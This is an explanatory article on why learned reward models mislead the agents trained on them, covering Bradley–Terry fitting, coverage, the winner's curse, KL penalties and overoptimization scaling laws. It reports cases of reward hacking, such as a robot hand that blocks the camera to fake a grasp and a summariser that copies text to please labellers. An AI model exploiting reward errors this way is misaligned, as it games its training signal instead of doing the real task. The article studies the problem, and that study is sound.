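# How learned reward models fail when an agent leaves the data they were trained on

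## What does a reward model learn, and from which data?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. Developers train it on judgements, most often a person's choice between two samples of behaviour, and then use its output as the reward when they train an AI system by reinforcement learning. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. It became widely known through ChatGPT, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version September 2026) describes RLHF as now one of several stages in training language models, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers use RLHF mainly for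 style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

Judgements take time and money to collect, so they cover only a small range of behaviour, usually that of a single policy. Reinforcement learning then pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, which is often behaviour nobody judged.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent takes an action in the current state and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which in current systems is a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees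 of the target. The policy starts by switching the heater at random. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per trajectory, and after many episodes it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but nobody has a comparable line for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person could in principle watch the agent and give rewards directly, but agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and provides rewards for all that experience. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

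### From judgements to a reward

In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the agent acts in its environment, and the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from its trajectories. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare. The program fits the reward model to all the choices so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted reward as if the environment had supplied it.

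For language models, people compare texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four continuations. They asked for choices rather than absolute scores because people in their early experiments found it hard to score consistently, as Christiano and colleagues had also found. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

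To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each sample a score r and ties the scores to the judge's choices by

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The Bradley–Terry formula works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a judge perceives the true value of each option plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better. If the noise is drawn independently for each option from a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

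Fitting means choosing r so that the predicted probabilities match the choices. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for each judgement is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the judge picked. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. If r(A) = r(B), the formula gives each answer 50%, and the average loss is 0.69. If r(A) is 3 higher than r(B), the formula gives A 95%. The loss is then about 0.05 for each of the 73 people who chose A, but about 3.05 for each of the 27 who chose B, so the average rises to 0.86. The average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the predicted probability of A equals the observed 73%, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(73/27), or about 1.

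For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards at every step, so the network learns to score single moments even though people only compared clips. For a language model, r is usually one score for the whole response. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the case. Under this assumption, the predicted preference never exceeds 95%, and a 73% share implies a difference in r of about 1.13 instead of about 1.

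### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and the data cannot fix the zero point. Zeng and colleagues write that a set of preferences generally has no unique best-fitting reward function, but that it does once someone fixes the reward of a reference action. In practice, developers set the zero by convention. OpenAI's team shifted the InstructGPT reward so that the labellers' example answers averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues normalized theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the base policy's outputs.

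For language models, comparisons leave more than a single constant undetermined. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own zero point, and a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. This does little harm, because training also compares responses to the same prompt. The constant matters more in games where an agent can end an episode early, because a constant bonus at every step favors long episodes whatever happens in them. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their environments because the timing of an episode's end can also reveal what the task is.

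The other gap, which no convention can fix, concerns answers that appeared in no pair. Suppose C is such an answer. The loss contains no term for it, so a network with r(C) = −5 fits the 100 judgements as well as one with r(C) = +5, but a policy trained on the first would avoid C and a policy trained on the second would seek it out. The network's output for C depends on its architecture, its initial weights and how closely C resembles the answers in the data. This often works. A light paraphrase of A, for example, will probably score about as well as A. There is less reason to trust the output for answers far from the data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that common network designs extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, so the predicted reward can go towards plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs.

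### Starting near the data, or far from it

How much the second gap matters depends on where the agent starts and how far it moves from there. Researchers use reward models in two quite different settings.

A fine-tuned language model starts at the base policy, the model whose outputs people judged, or very close to it. Most of the comparisons for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* came from models that had only imitated human answers, and reinforcement learning began from a model of that kind. Developers also add a penalty for moving away, which they calculate from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

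KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all possible responses y to a prompt. In words: take the responses that π gives, ask how many times likelier π makes each one than π₀ does, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the base policy gives two answers half the time each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the new policy always gives one answer that the base policy gave once in a thousand tries, it is ln(1000), or 6.9 nats.

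The KL penalty changes the reward for a response y to a prompt x from r(x, y) to

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where β sets the strength. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for it, among them that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where r is valid. It is a looser tether than it may sound. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). A response that the base policy can never give therefore stays at probability zero, but a rare response can become very common. For summaries of news articles Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the optimum, an advantage of 1 in predicted reward, which on their scale is one standard deviation, then multiplies the odds of a response by exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training runs can stop well short of the optimum, as theirs did in a test with a known reward.

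In their sentiment experiment, the team let the policy move 10 nats from the base policy. A policy that kept only the highest-scoring 1 in 22,000 of the base policy's continuations would be that far away. The smallest training set that worked well had 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, so it held at most 20,000 continuations. Almost all of the filtered policy's output would therefore be of a kind that the training set contained once, if at all. Yet people preferred the resulting model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Positive sentiment is probably easy to extrapolate, and the actual policy need not have had this extreme form, so the result is encouraging for simple goals but is little evidence about hard ones.

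An agent trained from scratch has no such starting point. Its policy begins with random weights and has not been trained to imitate humans. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with video games and simulated robots, the first clips that people compared came from an untrained policy. A competent player spends its time in situations that random play almost never reaches. A KL penalty would not help, because an agent that stayed close to random behaviour would not learn the task. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When a team later froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

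In the standard setup for language models, as Lambert explains, prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a response does not determine the next prompt, and only the responses drift away from the reward model's training data. In a game, every action affects which states come next, so a small change in policy can take the agent into a part of the game that appears nowhere in the comparisons. Language models that hold long conversations lie somewhere between, because their earlier outputs become part of their later input.

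### Shifted data and mistaken judges

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is used on. For reward models, training the policy itself produces the shift. Ziegler and colleagues expected a large shift whenever the trained policy differs much from the base policy. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that the reward model tends to be inaccurate "precisely where the policy will learn to go". Coverage is how well the judged samples include the behaviour that a given policy produces, so it depends on the policy as well as the data. For example, a dataset of beginners' games covers beginners' play well but experts' play badly.

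Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model that is accurate off-policy, "on states the agent has never visited", as well as on those the current policy reaches. Accurate rewards there would encourage the agent to explore promising behaviour it has not yet tried and steer it away from harmful behaviour before it tries it. The second benefit matters more outside simulations, where a cooking robot should not have to use a poisonous ingredient once to learn that this is bad. They also thought that distributional shift threatens the reward model more than the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. They had no principled solution, but as stopgaps they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training data until it covers every relevant case.

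Distribution shift is one of two broad reasons why a learned reward can differ from the true reward, the quantity that the reward model should predict. The other is disagreement among human judges, which affects the sampled data too. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and Casper and colleagues report rates between 63% and 77% across three projects. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four texts themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

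This disagreement is tolerable if it is random, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for some noise, and extra noise mostly shrinks the differences between scores without reversing their order. Mistakes that labellers share are worse, because the reward model learns them. Ziegler's labellers seem to have used copied text as a quick sign of an accurate summary. The fine-tuned model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by wide margins. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, because this looked like grasping on a flat video image. In both cases the reward model may have predicted the human judgments very well.

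More careful judges or a second camera would help with errors of this kind, but not with answer C, which nobody judged. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model can go wrong in this way even when every label is correct. The two causes are hard to separate with human labels, because a policy that drifts far enough may produce behaviour that is both new to the reward model and difficult for people to judge. Many experiments therefore replace the human with a program that always prefers the sample with the higher true reward, which may be a game score, a simulator's reward, or the score from a "gold" reward model, a large model that stands in for human judgement. The program makes no mistakes by construction, so any remaining error comes from the reward model and its data.

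## Why can a reward model with a low test error mislead the agent trained on it?

Developers test a reward model on judged samples that they kept out of its training. The test error is the average gap between predicted and true reward on those samples or, for comparison data, the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Both are averages over the sampled data, whereas policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, whether or not it resembles those samples. In Casper and colleagues' formulas, the reward model's loss is a sum over examples from the base model, while the policy's objective is an average over examples from the new policy. The reward model can do very well on the first set of examples and badly on the second.

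### Picking the highest prediction

Suppose an agent can choose among some judged behaviours with a true reward of 1 and 1,000 unjudged ones with a true reward of 0. The reward model's predictions for the judged behaviours are off by 0.1, so the highest is 1.1. Its errors on the unjudged ones are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These predictions are unbiased, but the highest of the 1,000 is typically about 3.2, so an agent that picks the behaviour with the highest prediction gets a true reward of 0. A test on new samples of the judged behaviours still gives an error of 0.1.

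The errors cancel out on average, but the agent ignores the behaviours that the model underrates and picks the one that the model overrates most. More options make this worse. The highest prediction averages about 1.5 among 10 unjudged behaviours and about 4.9 among a million. Even with 10, the agent picks a worthless behaviour about 77% of the time.

The result in this example depends on how large the errors are and how independent they are. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest of 1,000 would be about 1.0, and the agent would usually stay with a judged behaviour. If a single shared error moved all 1,000 predictions up or down together, the agent would choose wrongly only 14% of the time. Real networks have partly shared errors because they tend to give similar scores to similar inputs.

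Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the second term in 2006. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that even with unbiased noise, picking the highest estimate can lose unboundedly more than the best possible rule. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023), by Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, studies a setting where the chooser can correct for the noise because its standard deviation is known for every option, and a multiple of it can be subtracted from each estimate. In the example, subtracting three standard deviations leaves the best judged behaviour at 0.8 and the best unjudged one at about 0.2. A standard reward model outputs a score without a standard deviation, so this correction first requires an estimate of how wrong the score might be.

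### Errors that more data would not remove

A model with a low average error can badly overestimate the option it ranks highest, even when the data contain no noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment has a level between 0 and 1. Suppose its benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 0.99, then drops to 0 at level 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, spread evenly over all levels. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.06, but the line is highest at level 1, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Moving the peak closer to level 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small while increasing the error at level 1. A second line fitted to fresh data would be the same, so comparing the two would not reveal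 the error.

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single variable, but argue that inputs with many dimensions leave far more room for small regions of large error. They also simulated a more realistic case, assigning refugees to cities, and designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published method still predicted employment gains of around 60%.

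A reward model can rank test pairs accurately and still mislead the agent trained on it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons labeled using the true reward. In one task, the robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly. But in most of the recorded trajectories the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position were nearly interchangeable. The model learned to reward the signed difference, so the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. A policy trained on this reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a task of scratching an itch, the reward model's test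 accuracy was 93%, but the policy trained on it succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward.

In these results, the data lacked examples of the particular bad behaviour that the reward model would score too highly, and nobody knew before training which behaviour that was. The data did include good behaviour, because Tien and colleagues made the trajectories by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the worse policy a score of 277 and the better one 124. Training had therefore found behaviour that the reward model rated highly, so weak optimisation does not explain the results.

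For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. One possible reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks contain a fixed set of outputs, whereas during training the reward model scores only outputs of the current policy.

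### How small changes add up over many steps

In the first example, the unjudged behaviours existed from the start. An agent that acts over many steps can also reach unjudged behaviour by combining familiar actions.

Suppose a base policy chooses between actions a and b with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and developers record 10,000 trajectories. About half of the actions at every step are a, but the data probably contain no trajectory with a at all 20 steps. Such a trajectory has a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million, so its expected number of appearances in the data is 0.01. About two trajectories will have 18 or more a's, and most likely none will have 19 or 20. A policy that always chooses a has a KL divergence of 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, from the base policy.

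The policy need not change so drastically at any single step. If it chooses *a* 90% of the time, each step adds 0.37 nats, for a total of 7.4, and its average trajectory has 18 *a*'s. Over longer sequences, even smaller changes suffice. In a 500-word response, a change of 0.02 nats per word adds up to 10 nats, the most Ziegler and colleagues let their policy move in the sentiment experiment.

Whether this does harm depends on the true reward. If every a adds the same amount to the reward, a reward model can learn that amount from ordinary trajectories and add it up correctly for 20 a's. If the actions interact, the data may not show how. For example, one compliment to the user might improve an answer, while twenty would ruin it, and a dataset in which no answer has more than three compliments doesn't show where they start to make answers worse.

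### From coverage to regret

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy goes beyond the data. It is the largest ratio, over all behaviours y, between the probability of y under the policy π and its probability under the distribution μ that produced the data:

C = max π(y)/μ(y).

For the policy that always chooses a, C is 2^20, or about a million. If the policy produces anything that μ never produces, C is infinite, as in the example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours.

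Because π(y) is never more than C times μ(y), the average error on the policy's behaviour is at most C times the average error on the data. This leads to a bound on regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest predicted reward. The only way π̂ can be worse than π* is that the reward model underrates π*, overrates π̂, or does both. So

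regret ≤ average error on π* + average error on π̂ ≤ 2C × average error on the data,

as long as C is large enough for both policies. If the average error is 0.01 and C is 10, the regret is at most 0.2. If C is a million, the bound is 20,000, which guarantees nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1.

A low error therefore guarantees low regret if it is small compared with 1/C. If every behaviour has at least some minimum probability in the data, a low enough error always exists, but no single error level is low enough for every data distribution. For example, suppose the best behaviour has a true reward of 0.9, and a behaviour with a true reward of 0 makes up less than 0.1% of the data. A reward model that gives the worthless behaviour a score of 1 and scores everything else correctly has an average error below 0.001, but an agent that follows it has a regret of 0.9.

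A cleverer training method cannot remove the problem altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, considered methods that can draw responses from a base policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. They measure coverage by the average ratio under the target policy instead of the largest one, and error by the mean squared error ε² on the base policy's responses. For any such method, they prove, there is a case in which the regret is at least

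¼ × √(C × ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, this is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues also analysed best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Their upper bound on the method's regret has two main parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows with √N, because a larger batch also contains more of the rare responses on which the reward model is less reliable. Going from 100 to 10,000 responses divides the first part by about 100 and multiplies the second by 10. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased.

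When an agent acts over many steps, the ratio for a whole trajectory can be far larger than the ratio at each step. In the 20-step example, the ratio is 2 at each step and 2^20 for the trajectory. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that a low ratio per step does not guarantee low regret when judges compare whole trajectories. In the worst case, the regret stays above a fixed level however many comparisons there are, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

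For example, suppose every recorded trajectory has two steps and is either ab or ba, with each action appearing half the time at each step, and judges find the two trajectories equally good. Their judgements are equally consistent with a being the better action at both steps, which would make aa best, and with b being better at both steps, which would make bb best. More comparisons between ab and ba would never show which is right.

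*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a more favourable result from 2025 for data with one outcome signal per trajectory. The method estimates a reward for each step from these signals, and the amount of data it needs depends on the ratio per step. The result must depend on further conditions, because numerical scores for ab and ba would leave the same ambiguity. If the base policy chose each action independently, as in the 20-step example, all four combinations would occur and the ambiguity would disappear.

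### Covering every policy, or only nearby ones

The bound on regret needs a value of C that holds for whatever policy training produces, and nobody knows that policy in advance. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to deal with this.

Global coverage requires a single value of C that works for all possible policies. A policy could give any one response every time, so the base policy must give every possible response with a probability of at least 1/C. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^235 sequences of 50 words, so at least one of them has a probability of 10^−235 or less. C is then at least 10^235, which is too large to be useful.

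Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough to bound regret in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy under the penalty stays within 2R/β nats of the base policy. Its regret is at most of the order of C times the square root of the mean squared error, where C is the local coefficient. This measure of regret counts the KL penalty as part of the goal.

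Unlike methods that train a separate reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It controls the policy's divergence from the base policy only on responses in the data, so training can shift probability to responses that the base policy never gives. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee.

The local coefficient can still be enormous when the KL divergence is small. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy gives 1% of the time has little weight. That response could be e^100 times likelier than under the base policy, and the total divergence would still be just under 1 nat. Song and colleagues derive a general formula for this exponential growth, so they have to assume that the coefficient is reasonably small.

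However, the ratio exaggerates the danger in such a case, because the other 99% of responses may be fine. A more useful measure is often the share of its output that a policy can shift into a bad region. Suppose the base policy gives a bad kind of response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates all responses of this kind. A policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most 1 nat can give them up to just under 10% of the time. The maximum rises to 76% at 10 nats and 100% at 13.8 nats. A KL limit therefore gives little protection against rare errors unless it is tight.

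A weak KL penalty gives as little protection as a loose limit. With β at 0.1, a predicted advantage of only 1.4 makes a one-in-a-million response as likely as all the others combined, while with β at 1 it takes an advantage of 13.8. The stronger penalty also holds back rare responses that really are better, which limits how much the agent can improve.

All this assumes that the comparisons came from the base policy. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' outputs, so a policy can stay close to the base policy and still move away from the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a case with three options in which the starting policy chooses each equally often. The best option appears often in the data, but a bad one appears very rarely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option whose reward is 1 lower still wins 27% of comparisons, so the bad option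 may win its only comparison by luck. For DPO and several related methods, they prove that a single such comparison can lower the trained policy's reward by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 9.9%. This holds for datasets of any size, because the extra data can all concern the other options.

### Worst cases and real networks

These theorems show what can happen at a given test error, but not what a typical network will do. The coverage coefficient treats every behaviour as a separate case, so it ignores the possibility that learning to score 17 a's accurately helps a model score 18. Networks often generalise well, as in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment.

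Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient that takes generalisation into account. It is the largest error about the target policy, relative to error on the recorded pairs, that any reward function the model could represent can have. For the policy that always chooses a, the coefficient is at most √C, or 1,024, if the model can represent any function. If the model can only assign a fixed value to each a, the coefficient is √10, or about 3.2. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so assuming this restriction on the model reduces a factor of about a million to a factor of 10.

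The saving is real only if the assumption is true. If the true reward falls after the eighteenth a, a model that adds up fixed values makes the same mistake as Bastani and colleagues' straight line. The feeding robot's reward model made much the same mistake by continuing a trend past the point where it held. Neural networks can represent a turning point, but without data beyond it, little in their training would make them place it correctly. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in practice, and Tien and colleagues' results are not enough on their own, because the researchers selected tasks that show the failure.

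Coverage also differs sharply between fine-tuned language models and agents trained from scratch. When people judge samples from the base policy and fine-tuning starts from that same policy, C is 1 at the start. The test error then measures the reward model's error on the policy's own outputs. It becomes less informative only as the policy moves away from the base policy, and the KL penalty slows that movement.

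For an agent trained from scratch, the relevant quantity is the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, at any step, between the best policy's occupancy measure and that of the policy that collected the data. It cites a 2021 proof that learning from a fixed dataset requires this ratio to be finite. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. The proof applies to agents that observe the true rewards in their data, but learning from comparisons is unlikely to be easier.

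Suppose the 20 steps are now rooms in a corridor, where action a leads to the next room and action b ends the episode. In 10,000 episodes, an agent that acts at random will typically get through 13 or 14 rooms at most, while a skilled agent gets through all 20 every time. The data in the earlier version included action a at every step, but the random agent's data now include nothing from the last few rooms. A reward model trained on them therefore has no examples from which to learn what those rooms are worth or which action is right there. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons as their agents improved. In the corridor, this would mean adding data from later rooms as the agent reached them, so that only the next few rooms were unfamiliar at any time.

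## How quickly does a reward model lose accuracy as a language model is trained on it?

To measure how fast a reward model loses accuracy as a language model moves away from the judged responses, researchers need the true reward at many points during training. Getting it from people is expensive, because each point takes many judgements and the differences are often small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a neural network instead of human judges.

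### A network as the judge

Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model wrote pairs of responses to prompts, and in each of 100,000 pairs the team labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score of its responses. The gold score was not used in the optimisation, so it measures how much of the predicted improvement was real by the gold model's standard.

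One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it gave its highest score, 0.95, to a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and clear trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

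The riddle also shows a weakness of the design. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, and most people would probably disagree. The gold model is also a network trained on limited data, so a policy that leaves the small model's training data may also leave the gold model's. The experiments measure how far the small model departs from the gold model, so they miss any error the two share. Gao and colleagues give a related problem as their main limitation, which is that the setup leaves out differences between the labels and what people want. The small models also had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from labels without noise. Its judgements may have been easier for them to learn than a person's, in which case the experiments understate the problem.

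### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) offers an explanation for the square root. A small change to a policy alters the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to its square. For example, suppose the initial policy gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Giving the better answer 55% of the time adds 0.05 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Giving it 60% of the time adds 0.10 and produces a divergence of 0.020 nats, so doubling the gain quadruples the divergence and doubles d.

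In both teams' experiments the predicted reward rose roughly in a straight line with d, at least after the early part of training. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, its gain over the initial policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β how fast the improvement wears off.

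The gain peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

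The predicted reward rises almost steadily, so the slope of the gold curve indicates how much of each further predicted gain is real. In best-of-n sampling, the slope falls by the same amount for every unit of d. In reinforcement learning, it falls by the same amount every time d doubles, so most of the loss comes early. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at the start, where its slope is infinite.

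Some made-up coefficients give a sense of scale. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses, which nobody would sample. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats and is gone at 148. Training can get well into that range, as Bai and colleagues report that their policies typically stayed below 100 nats.

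The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and the formula then fitted new results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. The exact shape of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and two similar methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. It fitted well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

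### Noise alone would not make the true reward fall

Even when a reward model's errors are pure noise, the response with the highest predicted reward tends to be worse than predicted, but selecting for higher predictions need not reduce the true reward. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has the same spread for every response. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, responses predicted to be 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above it, and those predicted to be 4 points above are only 2 points above. The true gain is half the predicted gain, but a higher prediction still means a higher true reward on average, so further optimisation doesn't lower the average true reward.

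Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that something else must cause the decline. They mainly suspect the reward model's behaviour outside its training data, where it may, for example, keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Another possibility is noise with a different distribution. The two explanations overlap if the errors are largest on unfamiliar responses, as in the earlier example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours.

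### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, so a larger model mainly slowed the loss of accuracy. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. In the made-up example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106. A similar error in estimating β would move the predicted peak just as far, so it is risky to use the formula to decide when to stop a new training run.

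More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models hardly did better than chance. One group trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models with the same test loss seemed about equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through their size or their data. They call this weak evidence, but it suggests that test error is more informative than *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* does. That paper found only a weak link between test accuracy and how well the resulting policy performed. One possible reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues' reward models belonged to one family and were trained on the same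 kind of data, so their test losses were easier to compare.

The team compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started from a better position and improved less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

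Most surprisingly, a stronger KL penalty increased the predicted reward at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, which relies on the penalty to keep the policy nearby but does not show that the penalty does this better than other methods. Bai and colleagues set their penalty to 0.001 per nat, which subtracts only 0.1 from the reward at 100 nats, and thought they might not need it.

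A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method can be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a lot of optimisation by best-of-n sampling but much less by reinforcement learning. Plotting the gold score against the predicted reward instead made the two methods look much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching the higher peak.

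### How far a given amount of data reaches

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule for the gain itself. They prove, for a simplified model, that no policy can beat the base policy by more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence from the base policy, in nats, that the developers allow. The true reward of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability p that a given response suits the current prompt reflects how much comparisons made for other prompts can help with this one. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit.

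The proof treats the two terms separately. The base policy's choices are independent of the rewards, so the rewards it gets follow the normal distribution. Raising the average of a normal distribution by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K).

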